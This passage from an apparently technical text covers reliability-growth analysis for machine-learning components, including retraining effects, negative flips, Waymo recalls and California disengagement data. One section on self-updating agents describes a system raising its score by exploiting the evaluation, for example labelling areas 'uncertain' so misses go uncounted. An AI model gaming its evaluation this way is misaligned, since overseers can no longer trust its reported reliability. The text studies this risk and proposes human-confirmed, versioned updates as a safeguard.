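Lowering the recognizer's threshold, say from 0.5 to 0.4, can add markers but never remove one, so it can't cause a new miss. If testers saved the recognizer's scores, an analyst can calculate the new numbers of misses and false alarms without another flight.

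Monitors can have a similar one-way property. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a repair that adds a check that can withhold a model's answers but not change them. The check can't produce a new wrong answer, but it can withhold a right one. Its developers therefore set its threshold on held-out groups of images to limit how many correct answers it would withhold. On the drone, a monitor might label a patch "uncertain" and leave it to the operator. Before installing the monitor, the program should specify in its failure definition whether an uncertain patch with a truck in it counts as a failure.

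The fastest fix is usually to restrict where and when the system operates. In 2026, robotaxis run by Waymo could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. It also restricted freeway driving because its cars might enter closed construction zones. Such limits can prevent accidents immediately, but they don't make the software better at recognizing a flood. An analyst should record them as a change in operating conditions, because otherwise the growth curve will show an improvement that disappears when the limits are lifted.

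### How retraining differs from a clamp

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce average error over all the training images. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that this does not constrain what the model does with any specific example or kind of example. Training can therefore lower the average error while making the model get some cases wrong that it used to get right.

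*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) gives a simple mathematical account of when this happens. Suppose the old weights are as good as they can be on the old scenes, so that the error there is at the bottom of a valley. For a small change Δ in the weights, the error on the old scenes rises by about

½ΔᵀHΔ

where H describes how steeply the valley curves upward in each direction. If the curvature is 100 for one weight and 1 for another, changing the first by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the error, and changing the second by 0.1 adds only 0.005. The damage therefore depends on whether learning about netted trucks moves weights that desert scenes rely on, as well as on the size of the change. The approximation holds only for small updates, and with millions of weights, developers are unlikely to know in advance which directions matter.

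Retraining can also be too narrow. If every new image shows the same netting in the same field, the recognizer may learn that netting, or even that field. The problem would then look fixed on the recorded examples, but the recognizer would still miss trucks under netting with other patterns.

The program also loses some of its test evidence when it retrains the recognizer, because the earlier hours come from a version that is no longer on the drone. Adding a clamp, by contrast, leaves the earlier hours as good evidence about the engine and radio. Pan and colleagues list a changed model among the events that make reliability evidence expire. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives rapid configuration changes as one reason testers struggle to generalize from particular tests. In *A Framework for the Assurance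 of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues call for periodic retesting and careful configuration control to catch regressions.

Developers can recover some of that evidence, which they couldn't do with a gearbox. If the drone recorded its video, they can run the new weights on the old footage and count the misses again. They have to leave out any flights that supplied training images. Replay is less trustworthy if the recognizer influences the flight path. For example, a drone that circles whatever it detects will have filmed what the old weights led it to, and the new weights might have led it elsewhere.

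Retraining on data from new conditions can also change which failures count. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) treats the training data as part of what defines an AI system's operating environment, so an object missing from the data lies outside it. On that view, adding winter images widens the envelope, and misses over snow that didn't count as failures last year will count this year. The stated envelope should be based on the mission instead, so that retraining can't change it.

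### Sixty percent or twenty

Suppose developers run the old and new models on the same 10,000 cases. The old model errs on 500. The new one gets 300 of those right, but it errs on 200 that the old one got right.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 9,300 | 200 |
| **Old model wrong** | 300 | 200 |

An engineer who reruns only the 500 known failures will see 300 successes and report an effectiveness of 60%. But the new model makes 400 errors in total, so the net reduction is only 20%. If the old recognizer erred 0.03 times per flight hour, or once every 33 hours on average, a 60% reduction would raise that average to 83 hours, while a 20% reduction would raise it to 42.

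Growth models can account for new failures only by lowering the fix effectiveness factor, so the analyst should enter 0.2. For the earlier drone with half of its B-mode failure rate in dispute, lowering the factor for that half from 0.6 to 0.2 reduces the growth potential from 208 hours to 156.

The comparison also needs enough cases. Only the 500 cases on which the models disagree help show which is better. If the models were equally good, chance would split those cases about 250 to 250, with a standard deviation of about 11, so a split of 300 to 200 is strong evidence of a real improvement. With 1,000 cases and a split of 30 to 20, the same percentages could easily be due to chance.

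Even a real net reduction in errors can leave users worse off. Suppose the 300 corrected errors were trucks at the edge of the image, which the operator usually finds on the next pass. The 200 new errors are vehicles close to friendly troops, and the program rates each as five times as serious. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring risk as the probability of a violation times its average severity. If the 200 errors that retraining left uncorrected are also minor, the old model scores 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the new one 0.04 × 3 = 0.12. Risk more than doubles even though there are a fifth fewer errors. In this example, retraining increases risk whenever a new error is more than 1.5 times as serious as a corrected one.

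The mix of test cases can have the same effect. Programs tend to collect many examples of whatever has been failing. If netted trucks are five times as common among the 10,000 cases as they are in use, and all 300 corrections involve netting, those corrections count as only 60 cases when weighted to match the operational profile. The 200 new errors would outweigh the corrections if those errors occur on ordinary scenes.

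### How often updates cause new errors

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that are negative flips. In the example, the rate is 2%. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) applied the measure to models retrained on more data than their predecessors, as in the drone program.

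Recent language models show the same pattern on a larger scale. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of openly available models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion weights. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 29 percentage points in each of the six updates they studied, which included Llama 3 to 3.1 and Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. Each model always output its most probable next word, so random variation in the answers could not cause flips.

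On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the old models had solved 43 to 125 of the problems in the comparison, depending on the update, and the new models failed 10 to 17 of those. On MBPP, a larger set, the old models had solved 121 to 296, and the new models failed 17 to 40 of those. Each update therefore broke at least 8% of the previously correct HumanEval answers and at least 5.7% of the MBPP ones. These were full releases, which can differ from their predecessors in much more than added data, so a light retraining of a recognizer may well do less damage.

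On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, updates tended to break the answers about which the old model was least confident. In the five updates between comparable models, a randomly chosen flip had a lower old confidence than a randomly chosen surviving answer 74% to 84% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The pattern was weak or absent on HumanEval, where the figure was 44% to 64%. Sheng and Lu tried other warning signals, including measures of how far the update had shifted the model's probabilities, and none worked best everywhere. A program therefore can't confine its retest to borderline cases.

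As a partial remedy, they also tested keeping the old model and sending it the 10% of requests that looked riskiest. In the best case they highlight, this repaired 29% of the flips and raised overall accuracy by 1.8 points. In other cases, the gain was small or absent because the old model also got some of those requests wrong. They picked the warning signals after seeing the results, so the method would probably do worse in service.

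Not all the evidence counts against retraining. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) examined almost 30 combinations of model and further training on 12 public benchmarks. They counted questions that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right, then subtracted the changes that guessing would produce. This correction matters on multiple-choice tests because, with four options and 70% accuracy both before and after training, guessing alone would turn about 3% of the answers from right to wrong.

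After this correction, forgetting was mostly low to moderate, well below what earlier research on sequential training had suggested. Larger models generally forgot less. Light training on small sets of reasoning examples caused little forgetting but also brought little improvement. Training narrowly on code caused consistently high forgetting and brought few gains elsewhere. Averages concealed some of the losses. A coding version of Qwen2.5 seemed to have forgotten little when judged by the usual before-and-after accuracy, but the question-by-question count showed moderate forgetting.

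Some of what Harmon and colleagues counted as forgetting was a change in how the models presented their answers. Models trained on code sometimes put the answer inside a program, where the scoring software had trouble finding it. A scoring board would still count this as a failure, since the user didn't get a usable answer, but it is easier to fix than lost knowledge. The models also sampled their answers with some randomness, which can cause changes that the correction for guessing does not remove.

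Developers can train specifically against negative flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) studies image classifiers that have to learn new categories. Its method protects the model's margin on the old categories, meaning the gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer. This reduces flips, but on its own it can leave the model undertrained on the new categories. A drone program that insisted on no new errors over desert might therefore have to accept a smaller improvement on netted trucks.

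### A fix on public roads

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how hard it is to judge a software repair from field reports. The company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the problem to a release dated August 20, 2025, which improved how the software predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had features to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The filing doesn't say whether the change involved retraining, but a retrained predictor could cause the same kind of failure.

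In October, Waymo found out why its cars were illegally passing school buses, and it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed the cars were now better than human drivers in these situations, though Austin's school district reported five more incidents that month. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) counts 19 documented violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

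We can't conclude from these counts that the fix failed, because they don't account for exposure. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months. If the later reports cover nine months of school, with the same number of bus encounters each month, a fix that cut the failure rate by 70% would still leave 2.7 incidents after it for every 2 before. A larger fleet would add to the later count. NHTSA's notice gives neither miles nor bus encounters, so nobody can calculate an effectiveness factor from it.

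The later incidents may not belong to the same failure mode either. The preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, describes a case in Austin on January 12 in which the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant a question asking whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past. The November update might have completely fixed the problem it was written for and still not have prevented this incident. An analyst would call the update weak if they grouped incidents by symptom but might call it excellent if they grouped them by cause, although the risk to children crossing the road depends on the total number of incidents.

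### Testing on the failures used for the repair

Testing a retrained model on its own training images can overstate the improvement. Suppose the drone program has recorded 100 misses of netted trucks. Developers add all 100 images to the training data and retrain the recognizer, which then detects 95 of the trucks in those same images. The retraining's effectiveness appears to be 95%, but a network with millions of weights can nearly memorize 100 individual images. On 100 netted trucks that neither model has seen, the old recognizer might miss 40 and the new one 28, for an effectiveness of 30%.

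Unlike a recognizer, a clamp can't memorize a flight, so flying the same profile again is a fair test of the joint. Engineers trained on hardware may see no reason to test a recognizer differently.

Flying over the missed trucks again, so that all the images are new, introduces another bias. Suppose the light and the angle cause the recognizer to miss a netted truck on 40% of passes. If the testers go back only to the trucks it missed, the recognizer will find about 60% of them without any retraining, and the program could mistake this for a fix that is 60% effective. In practice, some trucks are harder to detect than others, which makes the bias smaller but doesn't remove it. Testers can correct for it by also running the old weights on the images from the new passes.

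Repeated use also makes a test set gradually less reliable, even if none of its images enter the training data. Suppose developers produce 20 candidate models, all with a true error rate of 4%, and keep the one that does best on 1,000 test cases. If the candidates' errors are independent, the selected model's measured error rate will average about 2.8%, and the program will record a 30% improvement due entirely to chance. Candidates trained on similar data make similar errors, so the real effect is usually smaller, but it recurs each time the team consults the same test set.

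A fair test of the condition therefore needs several precautions:

- Testers define the condition and how they will sample it before the retraining.
- The test uses different trucks, places and days, and not just different frames of the same flights.
- Both the old and the new weights run on every test case.
- Someone other than the developers keeps the test cases, and replaces them once the results have influenced a design decision.

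*Vision in the Era of Agents (2026)*, a survey, separates gains on target tasks from the retention of earlier abilities and from transfer to new tasks or changed conditions. That separation suits the drone too, because testers can't tell from the original misses how broad the failure mode is. They can measure the effect of the retraining at increasing distances from the examples that went into it. In this example, the counts are averages per 1,000 encounters in use:

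| Condition | Encounters | Misses before | Misses after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same netting in new places | 10 | 9 | 1.8 | 80% |
| Other netting patterns | 50 | 20 | 14 | 30% |
| Uncovered vehicles in low light | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| Total | 160 | 39 | 25.8 | 34% |

A program could truthfully report any of these percentages as the effectiveness of the fix, depending on how it described the failure mode. The total is the safest choice, but it leaves out the other 840 encounters. If there were no misses in those encounters before retraining and there are five now, the overall reduction in misses is 21%.

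### Learning curves and Duane's line

Developers who train recognizers might find this too pessimistic. They routinely collect failures, retrain on them and get lower error rates, and this is one of the most dependable ways to improve a model. They could also argue that a reliability requirement concerns the total failure rate, so it doesn't matter if some individual cases get worse as long as that rate, weighted by severity and the operational profile, falls.

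That argument is correct as far as it goes, and the published updates support it, since every one that Sheng and Lu studied raised average accuracy. There is also a regularity behind it. In many kinds of machine learning, the error on new examples falls roughly as a power of the number of training examples, D:

error = aD^(−γ)

On logarithmic axes this is a straight descending line, like Duane's. If γ is 0.3, doubling the data cuts the error by 19%, and halving the error takes about ten times as much data. Returns diminish for much the same reason as in test flights, since common problems show up before rare ones.

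The formula helps explain why collecting failures works so well. Suppose only 100 of the 40,000 training images show netted trucks. Adding 300 more hardly changes the total, but it quadruples the number of netted-truck images. If the same power law holds for netted trucks alone, misses of them fall by 34%.

But the horizontal axis is different for a recognizer. Duane plotted failures against test hours, which were a reasonable stand-in for repairs because engineers kept fixing what the tests exposed. A recognizer that flies 1,000 hours doesn't improve at all if nobody labels the images, though it may improve a great deal without any flights if the developers buy 100,000 good images instead.

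The two axes can be linked if each flight hour supplies a steady number of labeled images. With 40,000 images at the start and 20 more per hour, the error is proportional to

(40,000 + 20T)^(−0.3)

where T is the flight hours. The first 1,000 hours lower the error by 11% and the next 1,000 by 8%. This is not a power law in T, because most of the data came from before the test. An analyst who fits one anyway will get a curve that depends on the labeling budget, and its forecast will fail when the budget changes.

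The learning curve also applies only to examples that resemble the training data. Training on more desert images should lower the recognizer's error in the desert but may do nothing for its error in snow. The curve can also flatten, as it would for trucks whose netting looks identical to scrub. And because the curve describes an average, it doesn't limit the number of negative flips along the way. The curve is useful for planning how much data to collect, but showing that a particular retraining worked still requires testing the new weights.

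### When the system retrains itself

All of this assumes that people decide when to retrain. Some AI agents now update themselves, either by changing their own weights or by storing lessons from earlier tasks that change their later behavior. Pan and colleagues (2026) propose treating every update such a system keeps as a repair with its own version number. Each version would go through independent testing, and analysts would compare failure records from before and after the change. People would have to confirm any consequential modification. Field records would include what changed, how much the system was used afterward, and what happened.

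Besides the problems of ordinary retraining, Pan and colleagues warn that a higher score may come from exploiting the evaluation. For instance, a recognizer that updated itself to reduce its recorded misses might learn to mark large areas as "uncertain" if uncertain areas never counted as failures.

Experimenters have begun to test such systems version by version. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares ten ways for agents to learn from experience, measuring each before learning starts and after each of five opportunities to update. The tests measure gains on new tasks, losses on earlier ones and whether the agent can revise an outdated rule. Some of the methods test an update on earlier cases before adopting it, much as a cautious drone program would replay old flights.

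The proposal is a sound way to keep records, but failure records alone are rarely enough to judge a single update. Suppose a drone fails 0.02 times per hour and changes its own weights every 50 hours. Each version then fails once on average, and a version with half the failure rate would average 0.5 failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the program would need about 2,300 flight hours on each version, or 46 times as long as a version lasts. The program could let the drone update less often, or test every proposed version before takeoff on a set of recorded flights that the drone never trains on.

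## What growth curves fitted to machine-learning data have shown

Few programs have failure records long enough to fit a growth curve to a learned component. Self-driving car programs come closest, because companies test the cars over millions of miles. California requires companies testing there to report when the automation disengages or a human takes over. Researchers have fitted growth curves to those reports and tried related models on an image classifier under attack and on a simulated car's perception system.

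### California's test records

Since 2014, California has allowed companies to test self-driving cars on public roads with a human in the driver's seat. Each year the companies must report their disengagements, which are the times a car left autonomous mode because the technology failed or because the driver had to take control to stay safe. They also report each car's monthly mileage, which gives analysts a measure of exposure.

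Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, studied disengagement reports from December 2017, when companies began giving exact dates, to November 2019. Of the 34 companies that reported disengagements in that period, they chose four that had tested extensively.

| Company | Cars | Disengagements | Miles | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
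|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 224 | 2,710,136 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 304 | 154 | 1,278,661 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 43 | 190,871 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 32 | 58 | 97,780 | 0.593 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, so a ranking by raw counts would be badly misleading.

The model gives each car its own failure intensity:

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the distance car i drives on day t, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the company's rate of disengagements per 1,000 miles on that day. If λ₀ falls, reliability is growing. The model measures time by calendar date, whereas the Crow-AMSAA model uses accumulated test time. Calendar time suits software, since a company can update every car at once, but the curve also reflects anything else that changed over the two years, such as the routes.

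Hong, Min and colleagues tried three curves from software reliability for the rate λ₀. Under the Musa-Okumoto model, the rate can only fall. Under the Gompertz and Weibull models, it may rise for a while but eventually falls toward zero. Because all three curves have improvement built in, a good fit to one of them is weak evidence of reliability growth. To check whether these curves were adequate, the team also fitted a spline, a flexible curve made of smooth pieces that lets the rate rise or fall at any point.

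Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025) write in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* that the results suggest reliability was improving at Waymo and Cruise. DR-AIR, a public repository of AI reliability data, includes the cleaned California files, so anyone can repeat the analysis.

### The 2026 reanalysis

In September 2026, Pan and colleagues did so with a simpler model. They added up each company's disengagements by month, 479 in all across the four companies, and fitted

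expected disengagements in month t = miles driven × e^(α + βt)

Here β is the monthly change in the logarithm of the disengagement rate, so a negative value means reliability growth. It is different from the β of the Crow-AMSAA model. The whole-period column below applies each slope to the 23 monthly steps from the first month to the last.

| Company | Slope β | Change per month | Change over the whole period | Dispersion φ | Standard error of β |
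|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −0.021 | −2.1% | −38% | 2.03 | 0.016 |
| Cruise | −0.072 | −7.0% | −81% | 1.09 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | −0.146 | −13.6% | −97% | 2.99 | 0.042 |
| Zoox | +0.008 | +0.8% | +20% | 1.12 | 0.023 |

On the slopes alone, three of the four companies were improving. Whether to believe that depends on how much the monthly counts bounce around.

The usual model for counts, the Poisson distribution, assumes that events are independent. The variance of a count then equals its average. Waymo had about nine disengagements a month, so chance alone should typically move a month's count by about three. The dispersion φ compares the actual scatter with this ideal:

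φ = (sum of (actual − expected)² / expected over all months) / (number of months − 2)

A φ of about 1 means the counts vary as much as independent events would. Waymo's φ is 2.03, so its counts had about twice that variance. This overdispersion occurs when failures come in bunches, for instance because a software release was bad or the fleet spent a month on a difficult route.

Bunched failures contain less information than independent ones. With a φ of 2.03, Waymo's 224 disengagements contain only about as much information as 110 independent ones. Multiplying the standard error by √φ (1.42 here) corrects for the bunching and raises the error from 0.011 to 0.016.

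Waymo may well have been improving, but these data can't show it. Even before this correction, the slope was 1.9 standard errors below zero, just short of the usual cutoff of 1.96. Afterward it was only 1.3 standard errors below zero, with a 95% interval from −0.052 to +0.010. Over the two years, that interval corresponds to anything from a 70% fall in the disengagement rate to a 27% rise.

The slopes for Cruise and Pony AI are still clearly negative after the correction. Pony AI's result deserves some caution because it rests on 43 events, whose scatter was three times what independent events would produce. Zoox drove fewer than 100,000 miles, too few to say much about its trend.

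Pan and colleagues conclude that continued testing at Cruise and Pony AI was consistent with measurable improvement per mile, but for Waymo they recommend further monitoring instead of a claim of progress. They note that their correction widens the error bars but does not explain why the failures clustered, and that monthly totals hide differences between cars.

The two analyses therefore reach different conclusions about Waymo from the same data. The earlier one has the advantage of following individual cars. But the trend is clear under one reasonable model and uncertain under another, so it seems too weak to support a claim of growth.

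### What a disengagement measures

Even Cruise's clear trend is in disengagements, which depend on test drivers as well as software. Suppose a car makes ten hazardous errors in 100,000 miles. The driver takes over in time for nine of them, and also takes over 20 times when the car would have been fine, so the company reports 29 disengagements. The company then leaves the software unchanged but tells its drivers to take over less readily. Over the next 100,000 miles, they take over unnecessarily only five times, but catch only seven of ten hazardous errors. Reported disengagements fall by 59%, to 12, while the hazardous errors that nobody catches rise from one to three.

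Pan and colleagues likewise criticize disengagement records for missing hazardous behavior when nobody takes over. The records also depend on where the cars drive. Zoox tested in downtown San Francisco, so its high disengagement rate may partly reflect harder streets. A company that moved its testing to quieter suburbs would show reliability growth without fixing anything. Growth models assume constant test conditions and consistent scoring, but the California reports don't guarantee either.

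Companies must also report collisions, which are closer to what the public cares about than disengagements are. But collisions are rarer, and the DR-AIR files don't identify which car was involved. Pan and colleagues warn against combining collisions with disengagements to get a bigger sample, unless the analyst also models how severe each event was.

The data are also dated, since they describe software from 2017 to 2019 with a driver behind the wheel. Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that Waymo's driverless service reached 14 cities in September 2026. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the service completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month in California alone. Most of this record depends on a test driver's judgment, and driverless cars have nobody on board to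 make it.

### A classifier that its developers attacked and retrained

Zheng and colleagues set up the DR-AIR data repository because companies usually keep reliability data to themselves. Some of its data can't support a growth curve. One file lists 72 reliability-related AI incidents, 29 of which involved deaths or injuries. Analysts can study the causes of these incidents, but they can't calculate a rate because nobody knows how many systems were in use or how many incidents went unreported.

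The closest thing in the repository to test-analyze-fix is an experiment by Faddi and colleagues on an image classifier. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, the procedure was:

1. Train a neural network on 50,000 photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection until it reaches a set accuracy, such as 70%.
2. Take the other 10,000 photographs and alter them to mislead the network.
3. Mix altered and clean images, run the network on the mixture and count the misclassifications.
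4. Retrain the network on the mixture and attack it again, for example 30 times.

The researchers used two attacks. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel's value slightly in whichever direction most increases the network's error. Projected gradient descent does much the same in several smaller steps. A number called ε limits how much each pixel's value can change.

They then fitted software growth models to the failure counts. These models assume a total number of failures, ω, that unlimited testing would eventually reveal. Each round reveals some fraction h of those that remain. If ω is 1,000 and h is 10%, the expected counts are 100, 90, 81 and so on. Covariates, meaning measured conditions such as ε or the mix of attacks, change the fraction:

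fraction revealed = 1 − (1 − h)^g, with g = e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The x's are the covariates and the b's are fitted weights. If a stronger attack in the second round raises g to 2, that round reveals 19% of the remaining 900 failures, or 171 instead of 90. A model without covariates could explain the jump only as chance or as a decline in reliability.

Pan and colleagues report that the learning rate, the attack mix and ε all improved the tracking of failures when used as covariates. A separate model tracked the network's accuracy as it fell under attack and then recovered with retraining. For a program like the drone's, these results suggest that an analyst should record test conditions and include them in the growth model instead of hoping that they stay constant.

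The fit looks better than it would be in practice, partly because the candidate covariates included the network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, on the same attacked images. That score is largely another measure of how many images the network got wrong. A model that uses it may track failures closely, but nobody can know the score until the test is over.

The total ω is also hard to interpret. In ordinary software, it represents a finite number of faults that programmers gradually remove, but an attacker can always generate new images. If retraining eventually left the network wrong on a steady 20% of each new batch, failures would keep accumulating in a straight line and would have no finite total.

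The definition of failure is also a problem. The researchers drew ε from the full range from 0 to 1. If they scaled pixel values from 0 to 1, as is usual, an ε near 1 allows a pixel to change from black to white. Some of the altered images may have been unrecognizable, and a scoring board might not count misclassifying them as failures. The failure "times" in a companion file are just the positions of the misclassified images in the list, so shuffling the images would change the times without changing the network.

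The most important question is whether the model can predict failures under attacks it has not seen. Faddi and colleagues fitted their models to 90% of the data and predicted the other 10%, which is better practice than judging by fit alone. But the experiment had 30 rounds, so they predicted only three, with the same network and the same two methods of attack. The fitted weights describe how failures change as the mix of those two methods shifts. They contain no information about other attacks, such as a printed patch on the roof of a truck, or about natural conditions such as snow.

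### Errors that trigger other errors

Growth models also assume that failures are independent. A self-driving car's perception system violates this assumption because some modules use the output of others. A camera module detects objects in two dimensions, and a lidar module, which measures distance with laser pulses, detects them in three. A localization module combines their outputs to locate each object. If the camera module misses a car, the localization module is more likely to get the car's position wrong or lose it.

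Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, model this directly. (The lead author is Fenglian Pan, not the Rong Pan of the California reanalysis.) A module's error intensity is a constant rate of its own plus a temporary increase after every upstream error:

λ(t) = λ₀ + sum over earlier upstream errors of αβe^(−β × time since that error)

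In this version, which they use for a numerical test, each upstream error causes α extra errors on average, and β sets how quickly the effect fades. They chose a λ₀ of 0.5, two upstream modules that each err at a rate of 0.2, and an α of 0.3 for both. The downstream module's long-run error rate is then

0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

so about 19% of its errors originate elsewhere. Halving the upstream error rates would lower the downstream rate to 0.56 without anyone touching the downstream module. An analyst who credited those fixes only with the upstream errors they removed would undervalue them. Triggering also makes failures bunch, which is one way that counts become overdispersed.

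Estimation is difficult in practice because the log records when the localization module failed, but not whether an earlier camera error caused it. The usual method calculates the probability that each earlier upstream error triggered each downstream error, so the computation grows with the square of the number of errors. Pan, Zhang and colleagues made estimation much faster by dividing the record into windows and ignoring triggering between windows.

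The windows must not be too short. On simulated records 5,000 time units long, the method recovered the true values well with 100 windows, estimating λ₀ at 0.494 and the α's at about 0.28. With 500 windows, the estimate of λ₀ rose to 0.533 and those of the α's fell to 0.25, because the method missed triggering that crossed a window boundary and attributed errors that came from upstream to the downstream module. On a real program, that mistake could lead engineers to work on the wrong module.

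The larger test used a physics-based driving simulator. The researchers injected errors into the two detection modules by adding noise to camera images and deleting lidar points. They chose the error probabilities to imitate weather, such as 40% for the camera module in snow and 60% in fog. The seven scenarios were clear weather and both constant and intermittent versions of snow, rain and fog. They repeated each 200-second run 30 times. They fitted the models to the first 180 seconds and predicted the number of errors in the last 20.

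The triggering model did about as well as ordinary growth curves and a constant rate when the weather was constant, and clearly better when it was intermittent. This is probably because the ordinary models averaged over good and bad periods, while the last 20 seconds fell entirely within a bad one. The same group had reported earlier that models without triggering predict less well, and the new results suggest that this matters mainly when conditions change.

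No module was repaired during these runs, so they contain no reliability growth, but they show that independence is a poor assumption for connected modules. The triggering model predicts localization errors from detection errors, but it does not predict when the next patch of fog will come. That is the hardest part of the forecast, and an analyst would need to know it to look more than a few seconds ahead.

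The assumption of a constant λ₀ is also doubtful. Pan, Zhang and colleagues justify it by saying that strict safety standards for cars push developers toward consistent performance. But a detector can meet a standard and still perform better in some scenes than in others, and the simulated weather depends on the detectors being worse in fog.

### A floor under the curve

A growth curve for a learned component might be more realistic if its failure rate leveled off above zero. Bastani and Chen proposed a similar model for AI programs in 1990, which Hong, Lian and colleagues discuss. The model combines two failure processes. One has a decreasing rate, like the failures from ordinary faults that engineers find and remove. The other has a constant rate and represents failures that debugging doesn't reduce, so the total rate can't fall below that constant.

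The arithmetic is the same as for A-modes, the failure modes that a program will not correct. A manager decides whether to redesign a radio, but the floor here comes from the limits of the software's method and remains even if every line of code is correct. The drone missed the truck under unfamiliar camouflage although nothing was broken, and that failure belongs to this constant process.

Leaving out the floor can ruin a forecast while hardly affecting the fit. Suppose the drone's expected failures by hour T are

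0.3T^0.5 + 0.004T

Only the power-law part shrinks as engineers fix problems. After 1,000 hours, the drone is expected to have failed about 13 times, and its true MTBF is 114 hours. An analyst who fits an ordinary Crow-AMSAA curve to a typical record gets a β of about 0.59 and a current MTBF of 126 hours. This estimate is close enough to the true value, and with 13 failures no statistical test would reject the curve.

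The same curve predicts an MTBF of 327 hours after 10,000 hours of testing, but the true figure will be 182 hours. Testing cannot raise the true MTBF above 250 hours, because the floor alone accounts for 0.004 failures per hour.

Estimating the floor from failure times is difficult for the same reason. If a curve with a floor and a curve without one both fit 13 failures, the analyst can't choose between them from the data. The scoring board's records are a better source because they show how many failures had no correctable cause.

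A recognizer's floor is constant only for one set of weights and one mix of conditions. Hong, Lian and colleagues list the operating environment, the data and the model as influences on AI reliability, and stress that these interact. A single constant can't represent those interactions, but it is still more realistic than a floor of zero.

### A forecast for self-driving cars

*A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (Perrone, 2024) uses Crow-AMSAA to forecast when several kinds of vehicle will drive themselves everywhere without human help. Its estimates include 2067 for consumer cars, 2081 for robotaxis and 2253 for highway trucks. Perrone founded and runs a company that makes self-driving systems.

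The growth part of the calculation sets the failure rate after t test miles to αt^(−β) and multiplies it by s, the number of deaths in a typical fatal failure. Solving for the miles needed to reach a target rate gives

miles = (α × s / target rate)^(1/β)

In this formula, β is the growth rate, which is 1 minus the β of the usual Crow-AMSAA model. For consumer cars, the inputs are:

| Input | Value | Basis |
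|---|---|---|
| Target rate | 1 death per 100 million miles | Chosen, slightly better than the human rate the paper uses |
| Starting coefficient α | 0.0001 | Assumed |
| Growth rate β | 0.4 | Assumed |
| Deaths per fatal failure s | 1 (2 for robotaxis, 5 for trucks) | Assumed |
| Test miles per year, real and simulated | 1 billion | Assumed |
| Difficulty of the driving conditions | 1 (0.9 for robotaxis, 0.4 for trucks) | Scored by judgment |

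The human death rate is the only measured quantity behind this part of the forecast. Perrone does not fit α or β to failure data from any vehicle, and uses the same values for mining trucks and family cars. Perrone calls the results rough estimates and asks for real data to calibrate them.

With these inputs, a consumer car needs 10,000^2.5, or 10 billion, test miles, which takes ten years. The growth rate is in the exponent, so small changes in it have a very large effect on the answer. The same formula gives about five weeks at a growth rate of 0.5 and 21,500 years at 0.3. Both rates are within the range Perrone considers plausible and within the historical range for defense systems. At the historical defense average of 0.34, the growth phase would last about 580 years, and the date for consumer cars would move from 2067 to about 2610.

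The date for trucks is also sensitive to s. Raising s from 1 to 5 multiplies the required miles by 56, which is why the date falls in the 23rd century. Perrone concedes that this result may mean the model is too conservative.

Events since then only partly test the forecast. It puts full revenue service for robotaxis in 2051, but by 2026 Waymo was already providing more than a million driverless trips a month to riders in California. Perrone knew that Waymo was charging fares, but didn't count this as full revenue service because the cars kept to limited areas and relied on remote staff. The scale of the service makes 2051 look too late. But the forecast's growth phase could last anywhere from five weeks to 21,500 years, so the forecast would be uninformative even if 2051 turned out to be right.

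### Fitting past counts and predicting new conditions

In 2015 the National Research Council doubted that growth models could predict reliability beyond the very near future. The studies of learned components have hardly tested such longer-range predictions. The classifier study predicted the remaining tenth of its experiment, and the perception study predicted the last 20 seconds of a 200-second run. The California analyses estimated past trends and made no testable forecasts.

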